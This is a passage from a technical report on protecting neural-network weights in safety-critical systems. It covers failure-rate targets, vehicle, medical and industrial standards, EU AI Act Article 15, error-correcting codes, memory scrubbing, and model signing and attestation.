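This is less than a tenth of the lowest rate in the SIL 4 range. The company had distributed about 37,000 of the devices. Even if all of them had run for five years, the estimate would imply only 0.12 such events, or about a one in nine chance of seeing any. A single event isn't enough to tell whether the patient was very unlucky or the estimate is too low.

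Boston Scientific did more than a numerical target would have required when it prepared a software update to prevent the abnormal energy delivery. It also advised against replacing the implants, because the surgery would have been considerably riskier than leaving them in place. ANZCDACC (2017), the committee that advises on cardiac devices in Australia and New Zealand, agreed and recommended no additional check-ups, since they can't detect this kind of corruption. In a September notice, Boston Scientific (2017) asked hospitals to confirm that the machines they use to program the implants had the new version, 4.04.

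FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EMBLEM SICD, Model A209* (2017) covers about 16,750 devices and lists the cause as "Software design". The company blamed radiation. The two explanations are compatible because, as with the Airbus A320, a particle strike may have started the event, but the designers could only change what the software did afterwards.

Neutrons in radiotherapy rooms can make pacemakers and defibrillators reset to a less suitable backup mode, according to a thesis at the German Aerospace Center (Plettenberg, 2025). Plettenberg writes that nobody has yet adequately quantified the effects of particle radiation on active implants.

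### Railways, process plants and the grid

Railway signalling is one of the few fields that regularly use SIL 4. Lundteigen explains that a railway has few other systems that could reduce the risk. If signalling lets two trains onto the same track, a driver may see the other train too late to brake. EN 50129, the European standard for signalling electronics, uses the same hourly ranges as IEC 61508. At SIL 3 and 4 it also requires that no single random hardware fault create a hazard. One common solution is to have two computers calculate the same result and to set the signals to red if the results differ. Stopping is normally safe for a train, so a railway can use checks that stop trains at any sign of a fault.

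Process plants, such as refineries, use IEC 61511. According to IEC (2026), the current package still contains the 2016 main part with a 2017 amendment. Manufacturers certify components under IEC 61508, and plant owners follow IEC 61511 to combine them into functions such as emergency shutdown. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and maintain.

An emergency shutdown may act less than once a year, so a hidden fault can wait a long time before it matters. For a single device, engineers estimate the average chance of failure when needed as

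undetected dangerous failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The division by two reflects that a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests. With 100 FIT and one test a year, the result is

0.0000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00044

which is in the SIL 3 range. If all the 100 FIT came from flipped bits in stored weights and the system reloaded its weights every day, the result would be 0.0000012, far below the SIL 4 range. A reload does nothing about a permanent defect, however, for which the plant still needs a real test.

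Neither railways nor process plants have standards under which a neural network could readily serve as the highest-integrity function. A neural network consists almost entirely of loops over millions of weights, and the rules for safety controllers can forbid loops. Lundteigen cites a controller from the engineering company ABB for functions up to SIL 3. Programmers who use its text-based language in a safety function may not write loops, because loops make a program harder to verify.

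Both industries can use a neural network if a conventional function guards it. A network could adjust a refinery's temperatures to save fuel while a separate shutdown system monitors the pressure. A flipped bit in the network might then waste fuel or trigger a shutdown, but it shouldn't cause an explosion. This works because a simple rule, such as a maximum pressure, separates safe states from dangerous ones. A driverless train can't detect a person on the track with such a rule, so the network would have to carry out the safety function itself, and only another sensor, such as radar, would help as a guard.

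Protection relays in the electricity grid, which disconnect a line after a short circuit, have their own standards, IEC 60255. A relay can fail by not disconnecting a damaged line or by disconnecting a healthy one, which may overload neighbouring lines. Unlike a train, the grid has no state that is always safe, so disconnecting a line isn't a safe default. Analog Devices mentions substations that shut down because of soft errors, but gives no details.

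### Security rules for vehicles, medical devices and plants

Functional-safety standards contain few requirements on deliberate attacks. The new edition of IEC 61508-2 requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they analyse hazards, but it sets no other requirements on the subject and refers to separate security standards.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. It centers on a threat analysis, in which the manufacturer lists what an attacker might want to alter, such as the weights of the perception network, and rates the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. The manufacturer then rates how feasible each attack is, for instance by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would require. The two ratings together determine the risk, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or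 accept it.

UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis compulsory. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life, including detecting new attacks. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. The list includes physical manipulation of a vehicle's electronics, with examples such as added or exchanged components, but not faults injected into a chip.

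US law has required cybersecurity plans for network-capable medical devices since March 2023. The FDA's premarket guidance describes what manufacturers should submit, including a threat model, a list of software components and the results of penetration tests. It also recommends closing unused debugging connections and checking the integrity of software while it runs. Such a check is relevant to attacks like Eclypsium's, which changed a model only after it was in memory, but the manufacturer would have to extend the check from the program to the weights.

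IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its four security levels correspond to the attacker a system should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a well-funded and highly motivated group. From the second level up, embedded devices need some resistance to physical tampering. A plant can therefore have a SIL 3 function with security level 1, which would be reliable against random faults but have little protection against a determined attacker.

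### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act covers both accidents and attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its environment. Redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve this. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, deceptive inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not list hardware fault attacks, but its general wording is broad enough to include them.

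The article sets no failure rate and leaves the Commission to encourage measurement methods. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the accompanying explanation, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when something abnormal happens. Such a mechanism suits software that reads mammograms better than it suits a ventilator, which a patient may depend on to breathe.

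Only high-risk systems have to meet these requirements, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

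Cars and trains belong to a group of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 15 is not one of those articles, so its requirements can apply to cars and trains only through later rules under vehicle and railway law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group and requires equivalent rules for it by 2 August 2028.

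The regulation also limits the term "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that only forecasts electricity demand to cut costs would therefore probably not qualify, even if a corrupted forecast could contribute to a blackout.

| Text | Application | Treatment of hardware fault attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published 2021, voluntary | Left to the manufacturer's threat analysis |
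| UN Regulation 155 | EU: new types since July 2022, all new vehicles since July 2024 | Names physical manipulation of electronics, not injected faults |
| FDA premarket guidance | Supports a law in force since March 2023 | General advice on physical access and running software |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | General requirement to resist physical tampering |
| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not named |

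Broad wording doesn't go out of date when researchers find a new attack. But it also allows a manufacturer who has never heard of Rowhammer to complete a threat analysis without considering it, and an assessor who doesn't know about it either may approve the analysis.

### Threats and rates in one safety case

Security rules rate how feasible an attack is because failure rates don't apply to deliberate attacks. According to the FDA's guidance, past data and models can't give the likelihood of a security incident, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Such a rating can change as soon as a new attack is published. Before GPUThor, an analyst could reasonably have rated an attack on a graphics card with ECC as very difficult. Its publication made that rating outdated but did not change the chance of a neutron flipping a bit in the same card.

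A safety case can bring the two kinds of evidence together. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. EN 50129 requires one for railway signalling. Geissler and colleagues drew up a prototype for a neural network exposed to soft errors, in which the probability of a loss is

loss = failure × [(1 − detection) + (1 − mitigation)]

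Here "failure" is the probability that a soft error occurs, and the other two terms are the probabilities that the system detects the error and that it corrects the effect. With 100 FIT of soft errors, 99% detection and 95% mitigation, the result is 100 × (0.01 + 0.05) = 6 FIT. The formula counts twice any error that the system neither detects nor corrects, so it slightly overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

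Neither the 100 FIT nor the 99% holds for a deliberate attack, so the safety case needs a separate branch for attacks. Both branches support a top-level claim such as "corrupted weights will not cause the train to pass a red signal". The accident branch uses failure rates and fault-injection results, and the attack branch uses the threat analysis, penetration tests and a plan for responding to new discoveries.

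The two branches aren't independent. The failure rates hold only if ECC is switched on and nobody can run hostile programs on the accelerator, and the security branch has to justify these assumptions. If an attack shows that either assumption is false, the 6 FIT figure no longer applies to the system. IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on coordinating the two kinds of work, and the new edition of IEC 61508-2 refers to it.

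Safety and security conflict most often over software updates. A security team wants to close a new gap within days. Under IEC 61508, the safety team must first examine whether the change could introduce a new hazard, and Lundteigen notes that this often sends the project back to an earlier phase of development. Boston Scientific expected to finish its update about two months after the patient's death, and still had to submit it to the authorities afterwards. During a delay that long, attackers who know about a security gap can exploit it, so the safety case should also cover how the device will stay safe until the update arrives.

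## Error-correcting memory for stored weights

The part of a safety case that covers accidental faults usually relies on memory that corrects flipped bits. This memory uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each word of data, computed from the data by a fixed rule. A flipped bit breaks the rule, and with enough extra bits the hardware can locate the flipped bit.

### From a parity bit to a Hamming code

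The simplest code adds a single parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The data 1011 contains three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If any one bit flips, the total becomes odd and the hardware detects an error. The parity bit doesn't identify which bit flipped, however, so the hardware can't repair it. A second flip makes the total even again, so two flips go undetected.

A Hamming code uses several parity bits, each covering a different group of positions. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, give the usual construction. The check bits go in the positions whose numbers are powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on), and the data fills the rest. For four data bits, the checks cover these positions:

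- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

With the data 1011 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, check bit 1 must be 0, check bit 2 must be 1 and check bit 4 must be 0 to make every group even. The memory therefore stores 0110011. Suppose position 5 then flips:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
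| Content | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the hardware reads the word, check 4 fails, check 2 passes and check 1 fails. Written in that order, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the result is 101, which is binary for 5, so the hardware flips position 5 back. The method also corrects errors in the check bits. If position 4 flips, only check 4 fails, and the result is 100, which is binary for 4.

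### Two and three wrong bits

This code fails if two bits flip. With errors in positions 5 and 6, checks 1 and 2 fail, but check 4 covers both positions and passes. The result is 011, or 3, so the hardware flips position 3, which was correct. This is called a miscorrection, and it leaves the word with three wrong bits instead of two.

SECDED prevents it by adding one more parity bit, which covers the whole word. The hardware then distinguishes four cases, which Raji and colleagues set out in a table like this one:

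| Position checks | Overall parity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Right | No error |
| At least one fails | Wrong | One error, which the hardware repairs |
| At least one fails | Right | Two errors, which it reports but cannot repair |
| All pass | Wrong | Only the overall parity bit has flipped |

The number of failed position checks does not indicate whether one bit or two flipped. The single flip in position 5 made two checks fail, although Raji and colleagues also write that two failed checks indicate a double error.

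Three flips in one word can defeat SECDED. If positions 3, 5 and 7 flip, only check 1 fails, and the overall parity is wrong because three is an odd number. A single error in position 1 gives the same result, so the hardware flips that bit, records a successful repair and delivers 0110 instead of 1011. In the GPUThor experiments on a real graphics card, Lin and colleagues saw the ECC change a fourth bit in a word with three flips and report a corrected error.

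The number of check bits depends on how many positions the checks must tell apart. Six position checks have 64 possible results, too few for a word with 64 data bits. Seven have 128, enough for the 64 data bits, the seven check bits themselves and the case of no error. The overall parity bit makes eight:

8 check bits ÷ 64 data bits = 12.5%

Some of the 128 results point to positions that don't exist, so the hardware can detect some triple errors, but it would still treat more than half of random triple errors as single ones. Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. A word of 256 data bits needs only 10, or 3.9%, but the code can then repair only one flip in 256 bits instead of one in 64.

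### Codes in on-chip memory and HBM

On-chip SRAM structures in NVIDIA's GPUs may have either SECDED or only parity, according to an application note (NVIDIA, 2023). Parity can detect a flip but not correct it, so the GPU counts the flip as an uncorrectable error. NVIDIA expects background radiation to cause a few of these errors and considers a card for replacement only after more than four. For weights, parity could be nearly as good as SECDED, because the chip can reload a correct copy from external memory. Activations have no second copy, so the chip would have to recompute them.

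HBM can have three layers of protection (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference*). The link to the processor has its own parity bits. The memory chips have on-die ECC, so they calculate and check the extra bits themselves. Many accelerators add another code in the memory controller, the circuit through which the processor reads and writes memory. HBM3's on-die code is symbol-based, according to JEDEC. It treats several bits as one symbol and can repair the symbol however many of its bits are wrong. With each read, the memory signals whether there was no error, one corrected error, several corrected errors or an uncorrected one (Synopsys, *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*).

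On-die ECC in ordinary memory is weaker. According to *HARP* (2021), LPDDR4 and DDR5 chips use Hamming codes that correct single errors, so two flips can cause the chip to miscorrect data before sending it to the controller. *Cerberus* (2026) describes a similar problem in HBM, where an on-die miscorrection can create more errors than the controller's code can repair. Because on-die ECC works only inside the memory chip, it can't detect corruption on the way to or from the processor, as Lockwood points out in *Types of DRAM faults*. In HBM, it also doesn't cover the vertical connections through the stack.

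Uncorrectable errors are therefore a regular event in large clusters. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), they caused 72 of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, one every 18 hours, although the GPUs had ECC both in the HBM3 and in the processor. Per GPU, this gives

72 ÷ (16,384 × 54 × 24 hours) × 1,000,000,000 = about 3,400 FIT

which is almost ninety times the 39 FIT that Google's proton test implies for a TPU's HBM at sea level. The chips differ, but such a wide gap suggests that defects and wear cause most uncorrectable HBM errors and particles only a few.

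Codes still repair the great majority of errors. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) reports 4.5 million corrected and 71 uncorrected errors in about two years on MareNostrum 3, a Spanish supercomputer with more than 25,000 memory modules. The machine's code was stronger than SECDED, and in some modules it could repair every wrong bit from one memory chip. One faulty cell can cause many corrected errors, so the 4.5 million errors do not mean 4.5 million separate faults.

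### Inline ECC in cars

A server's memory module can carry extra chips for the check bits. Cars mostly use LPDDR, whose channels have a fixed width of 16 bits, so a separate channel for check bits would be expensive, according to Synopsys' *Error Correction Code (ECC) in DDR Memories*. Inline ECC instead stores the check bits in the same memory as the data. This reduces capacity, and it reduces bandwidth because the controller needs extra commands to read and write the check bits. The controller can fetch the check bits for several consecutive addresses at once, so the penalty is smaller when a program reads memory in sequence, as neural networks mostly do with their weights.

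NVIDIA's documentation shows how the cost has fallen over several generations of its embedded computers:

| Platform | Loss of capacity | Loss of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE Pegasus, inline | One eighth (32 GB becomes 28 GB) | 10 to 12%, only above 100 GB per second |
| Orin, inline | One eighth | Not given |
| Thor, inline | One sixteenth | Not given, but more than with Alt-Link |
| Thor, Alt-Link | None | Not given, but less than with inline |
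| Newer DRIVE, separate storage | None | None |

The Pegasus figures come from NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code Memory on the Platform*, and the Orin figure comes from its *DRAM-ECC*. The Pegasus code needs only 10 check bits per 256 bits of data, but the controller reserves one 512-byte block in every eight, and most of that block holds no check bits. Alt-Link, described in NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, stores the check bits in a dedicated area inside certain Micron memory chips and sends them over a separate path. Micron, which sells its own replacement for inline ECC, says it recovers 15 to 25% of bandwidth and 11% of capacity.

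Software settings determine whether ECC is active. It was off by default on Pegasus. On the newer platform, it is on by default in production safety builds but not in development builds, according to NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*. Engineers who test a car with a development build may therefore do so without the ECC assumed in the safety case.

Some controllers can protect only part of the memory. Meng, Bai and Song, in *Deploying DDR Inline ECC on TDA4VE*, a guide to a Texas Instruments chip for cars and industry, list neural-network parameters among the regions worth protecting. They generally recommend full protection for systems that need safety certification. This is sensible because a flipped bit in the program or in an address can do as much harm as one in a weight. Full protection makes start-up longer. The memory contains random data without matching check bits when the power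 comes on, so the chip must write to every protected location once before it starts checking, or it will report errors that don't exist. Writing to 4 GB took about 147 milliseconds.

### Scrubbing

ECC hardware checks a word only when something reads it. In a control room that runs for months without a restart, the weights of a backup network may go unread the whole time. A flipped bit then remains uncorrected, and if a second bit flips in the same word, SECDED can no longer repair it.

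Reading the weights often does not fully solve this, because Orin's memory controller corrects a flipped bit on its way to the processor but leaves the wrong bit in the DRAM. The controller has to correct the same bit on every read until something writes to that location, and inference never writes to the weights.

Scrubbing corrects errors in stored data: a piece of hardware or a small separate processor reads through the memory on a schedule and writes corrected words back. On Orin, this runs continuously in the background. Thor pauses it during deep sleep, and HBM3 chips can scrub themselves while they refresh their contents. Pegasus uses "demand scrubbing", which repairs a location after a read reveals an error there, so it doesn't help with weights that are never read. AMD's *HBM Reliability Options Tab* (2025) describes a controller that scrubs only a chosen range of addresses, which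 must include the weights to protect them.

A worked example shows how much the interval matters. Take 4 GB of weights, stored as 500 million words with 64 data bits and 8 check bits each. At IEC 61508's default of 1,000 FIT per megabit, each bit flips about 10⁻¹² times an hour. Each 72-bit word therefore has 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ flips an hour, and the whole memory has one flip about every 28 hours. If flips are independent, the chance that two meet in the same word during one interval is approximately

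number of words × (flips per word in the interval)² ÷ 2

Without scrubbing or reloading for a year, each word has on average 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ × 8,760 = 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ flips, which gives

500,000,000 × (6.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ÷ 2 = about 0.0001

For a shorter interval, the chance per interval is much smaller, and multiplying it by the number of intervals gives the chance per year:

| Scrubbing interval | Chance of a double flip in a year | Average rate |
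|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 10,000 | 11 FIT |
| One day | 1 in 3.7 million | 0.03 FIT |
| One hour | 1 in 88 million | 0.001 FIT |

Without scrubbing, double flips alone would exceed the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows for a whole function, although SECDED would detect them and the car might handle them safely. Scrubbing once a day makes double flips negligible, as does restarting the car every day if it loads fresh weights each time. Scrubbing 4 GB every hour uses about 1.1 MB per second, a tiny fraction of the memory's bandwidth.

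A flip rate ten times below the IEC default would make double flips a hundred times rarer, because the formula squares the rate. The assumption that flips are independent is more doubtful. If one particle flips two bits of the same word at once, no scrubbing interval is short enough to prevent the double flip, so designers try to place neighbouring cells in different words.

### Retiring bad memory

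Scrubbing can't repair a cell that no longer holds its value. ECC corrects the bad bit on each read, but another flip in the same word is uncorrectable. At the rate used above, the word's other 71 bits flip at a combined 0.071 FIT. That hardly matters for one word, but a defect that puts one bad bit in each of a thousand words would add 71 FIT of uncorrectable errors.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have spare rows of memory to replace faulty ones. When the driver finds an uncorrectable error on a data-centre card such as the A100 or H100, it stops only the affected program and marks the page, a small section of memory, as unusable. At the next reset, the GPU permanently replaces the bad row with a spare, and the page becomes usable again. NVIDIA calls this row remapping. A GPU can remap up to 512 rows, with at most eight uncorrectable ones in any bank (a subdivision of the memory). Older GPUs could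 only retire pages, up to 64 in total.

Embedded computers use a cruder method. After a double-bit error, Orin records the address, reboots and stops using the bad page. Thor does the same and keeps two copies of its list of bad pages. On its own, this method is enough only for a fail-safe system.

### Codes designed for weights

SECDED protects all bits equally, but many bits in a network's weights hardly matter. Researchers have used this by storing check bits in place of unimportant bits or by protecting only the important ones.

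*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) takes the first approach with 8-bit weights. These can range from −128 to 127, but more than 99% of the weights in the networks studied had an absolute value below 64. For a weight between −64 and 63, the second-highest bit always equals the sign bit, so it is redundant. If seven of eight neighbouring weights are in this range, they have seven spare bits, exactly the number SECDED needs to protect the other 57. Guan and colleagues retrained each network so that a larger weight could occur only in every eighth place. When the hardware reads the weights, it copies each sign bit back into the spare position.

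They then flipped random bits in the stored weights. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for two image classifiers, where slightly negative values are chance gains:

| Protection | Extra memory | ResNet-18, 1 in 10,000 bits wrong | ResNet-18, 1 in 1,000 | SqueezeNet, 1 in 10,000 | SqueezeNet, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.35 | 72.96 | 9.39 | 64.83 |
| Parity, faulty weights set to zero | 12.5% | 0.59 | 4.35 | 0.66 | 8.16 |
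| Ordinary SECDED | 12.5% | −0.03 | 2.80 | 0.12 | 5.37 |
| SECDED in spare bits | 0 | −0.08 | 2.96 | 0.12 | 5.19 |

Using the spare bits worked as well as ordinary SECDED and needed no extra memory, but it required retraining and some additional wiring in the ECC hardware. Parity also did surprisingly well, because most weights are close to zero and replacing a faulty one with zero changes little. Raji and colleagues combine the two ideas by repairing single errors and setting a weight to zero after a double error. They tested this only on LeNet, a very small network for handwritten digits, and the method increased the chip area by 47.5%.

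These error rates are far higher than radiation would cause. Guan and colleagues suggest that flips can easily accumulate to one in 1,000 bits because weights stay in memory for a long time, but at the IEC default rate this would take about 114,000 years. The results are relevant to memory run at very low voltage to save power, to worn or cheap memory, and to some attacks. For a car with sound memory, the 12.5% saving is a better reason to use such a code than the accuracy it preserves at extreme error rates.

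The second approach is to protect only selected bits. An early example is Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, who trained a separate program to choose the bits. For BF16 numbers the choice is simpler, because the exponent bits matter most. Xie, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, flipped one in 1,000 bits in three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The figures are the worst results among the three models, as a percentage of normal accuracy:

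| Bits with errors | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 61.7% | 38.1% |
| Sign | 97.3% | 84.2% |
| Fraction | 96.8% | 94.0% |

At this error rate, protecting only the exponents left 93.5 to 95.7% of the memory's bandwidth for useful data, compared with 80.9 to 89.0% for protecting every bit. The MMLU column suggests protecting the sign as well, since it is only one bit in sixteen and one model lost almost 16% of its normal score without that protection.

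The same research group's other design, REACH, moves error correction from the HBM chips to the memory controller, where there is room for a much stronger code. Each 32-byte block has four check bytes that repair small errors, and a second code across 2,048 bytes restores blocks they can't. In simulations, REACH worked with up to one wrong bit in 1,000, while ordinary on-die ECC was adequate only up to about one in 10 million. REACH produced about 79% as many tokens per second as on-die ECC and would need 15.2 mm² of chip area and 17.5 watts.

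REACH is meant to make cheaper memory usable, so Xie and colleagues set a target of at most one failure per billion tokens. At the 110 tokens per second they simulated for Llama 3.1 8B, a system that only just met this target would have a failure rate of almost 400,000 FIT. The design may do much better at low error rates, but meeting its target would not make it suitable for a safety function.

A more recent scheme, described by Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) in *SANAI*, combines both approaches. It protects the highest bits of the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. A secret key determines how the check bits are hidden and which weights share a word, so an attacker can't easily concentrate flips in one word. The method needs no retraining or extra memory, but it can protect at most about 48% of a model. In tests on ten image networks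 and ten language models, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits wrong.

That result assumes that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the layers that hold the check bits. The stronger of SANAI's two codes adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits and can repair up to 12 errors in the resulting 136-bit word. At an error rate of 12%, the data bits contain about six errors on average, which the code can repair. If the check bits had the same error rate, each word would contain about 16 errors on average, and most words would be beyond repair. Radiation and ageing can cause errors in any layer, so the 12% figure does not apply to them.

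### What ECC leaves uncovered

ECC protects a number only while it is in memory. Once the hardware has checked a weight and passed it on, the weight goes through flip-flops, latches (another kind of one-bit store) and multipliers, which usually have no check bits. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) separates the two sources of error in one formula:

output = (weights + memory error) × input + calculation error

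ECC can correct memory errors but not calculation errors. This gap is large because most of the silent corruption in Google's proton test came from the TPU's core logic and on-chip SRAM.

ECC can also miss faults in the memory system. If an address bit flips, the memory may return an intact word from the wrong location, and its check bits will match. The ECC in NVIDIA's DRIVE computers therefore also covers the address. Each time it starts, DRIVE Pegasus tests the checking circuit for latent faults by injecting errors into the memory and confirming that the ECC detects them.

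ECC also can't detect data that was already wrong when it arrived. The controller calculates matching check bits for whatever value it receives, whether it comes from a damaged file or from privileged software overwriting a weight. Detecting such errors requires checking the weights against a record, such as a hash, made when they were known to be correct.

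## Checksums for stored weights and for the arithmetic

Such a record can be a check value of a few bytes that a device calculates from a whole file of weights. The device can repeat the calculation later and compare the results. How much a match proves depends on the kind of check value and on who could have changed it.

### What each kind of check detects

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit CRC detects any single flipped bit and any cluster of errors up to 32 bits long, and it misses about one in four billion of the larger random errors. But it protects only against accidental errors, because anyone can calculate a CRC and easily make two different files with the same one.

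A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If the correct hash is stored somewhere an attacker can't write, such as a chip's permanent memory, recomputing the hash and comparing the two will reveal any change to the weights. If the correct hash is stored in a file next to the weights, an attacker who can write to both files can change the weights and replace the hash to match.

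A digital signature removes that weakness. In the system that *Sentry* (2025) describes, the developer's software calculates the file's hash and signs the hash with a private key. The device needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who replaces both the weights and the hash still cannot create a valid signature. A message authentication code (MAC) uses the same secret key to create and check codes. It is faster than a signature, which suits repeated checks inside a device, but anyone who extracts the key can create valid codes.

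| Check value | Accidental change | Attacker who can change only the data | Attacker who can also rewrite the check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | Detects nearly all | Unreliable | No protection |
| Cryptographic hash | Detects | Detects | No protection |
| MAC | Detects | Detects | Detects while the key is secret |
| Digital signature | Detects | Detects | Detects while the private key is secret |

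A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the weights were right when the developer signed them.

### Signed models and converted copies

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a common tool for signing models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. Its format lists all of a model's files with a hash for each, and one signature covers the list. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. According to the tool's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the user's computer checks the signature and then recalculates the hashes.

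The signature helps only if the system blocks any model that fails the check. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), developers sign models, but enforcing the check on the servers that download them is still manual.

Many users also run a file that the developer never signed. Someone, often a third party, converts a language model's weights to about 4 bits each so that it fits on an ordinary computer, and the original signature doesn't cover the converted file. A user could check that file by converting the original weights again and comparing the two results bit for bit. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files and found that none recorded enough information to repeat the conversion.

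The missing details were often minor. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. They then added a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, and reproduced seven of eight files on an x86 processor and five of eight on an Arm processor. If the third party signs its own file, users know who made it, but not whether it matches the original. A carmaker can avoid the problem by signing the weights after the last conversion, in the exact form the chip will load.

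### From secure boot to loaded weights

In secure boot, a small program in permanent memory runs when the power comes on and checks the signature of the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Measured boot instead records a hash of each program without blocking any. The hardware can sign these records and send them to another computer as proof of what it started, a process called attestation.

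The weights are usually loaded later, so neither method covers them unless the program that loads them checks them too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected environments, makes this point in a post about its own product. It includes a single hash for all the weights in the attested start-up software, along with code that checks every read from disk against that hash. The software hashes each block of the file, then hashes the hashes together until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the software check one block without reading the rest.

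A program that checks a file and then reopens it leaves a brief opportunity for someone to swap the file. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader that avoids this by comparing the hash of the bytes in memory with the expected value, then passing those same bytes to the inference software without reopening the file. The loader hashes the weights again in the form presented to the inference software.

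Hashing a large model takes a while. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured 3.3 seconds for a file of 1 GiB, or roughly 325 megabytes per second. For a model of 100 GB this gives

100,000 MB ÷ 325 MB per second = about 308 seconds

or five minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, likewise put it at several minutes on an ordinary processor. A data centre can accept that at start-up, but a driver won't wait long before setting off, so a car needs a smaller model or dedicated hashing hardware.

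### The gap after loading

After these checks, the weights may stay in memory for hours or months. Spoczynski and Melara describe how the processor verifies a model and then sends it to the GPU, where someone with access to the GPU's memory or connection could still change it. They write that monitoring after the first check is typically absent or limited. Eclypsium's demonstration exploited this gap, and a bit flip that ECC misses can also corrupt the weights then.

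Spoczynski and Melara propose that the GPU hash the weights in its own memory, where inference reads them. They report that this takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That speed requires reading more than 1 TB per second, about the full memory bandwidth they give for a typical GPU, so frequent checks would compete with inference. Proving to an outsider that the GPU did the check would also require hardware support that they describe as a future feature.

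*AttestLLM* (2025) repeats attestation while a language model runs on a user's device. A protected part of the processor picks some of the model's layers at random, checks them, and stops the program if no answer comes in time. Random selection saves work but delays detection. Suppose each round covers 4 of 32 layers and one layer is damaged. The chance that 20 rounds all miss it is

(28 ÷ 32)²⁰ = about 7%

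With one round a minute, the device could easily use a damaged layer for several minutes.

Attestation can also fail on sound hardware. NVIDIA can repair certain Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty channels of their HBM3 memory. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the repair changes the hardware measurements that attestation compares, and drivers older than r550.127.05 report a mismatch. NVIDIA states that these failures are not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver. Until operators check the GPU's history, however, they cannot tell from the alarm whether a memory chip was repaired or tampered with.

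### Checking the weights during inference

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, built a weight check into inference itself. RADAR divides a network's 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps only two bits of the sum:

bit A = (sum ÷ 256, rounded down) mod 2

bit B = (sum ÷ 128, rounded down) mod 2

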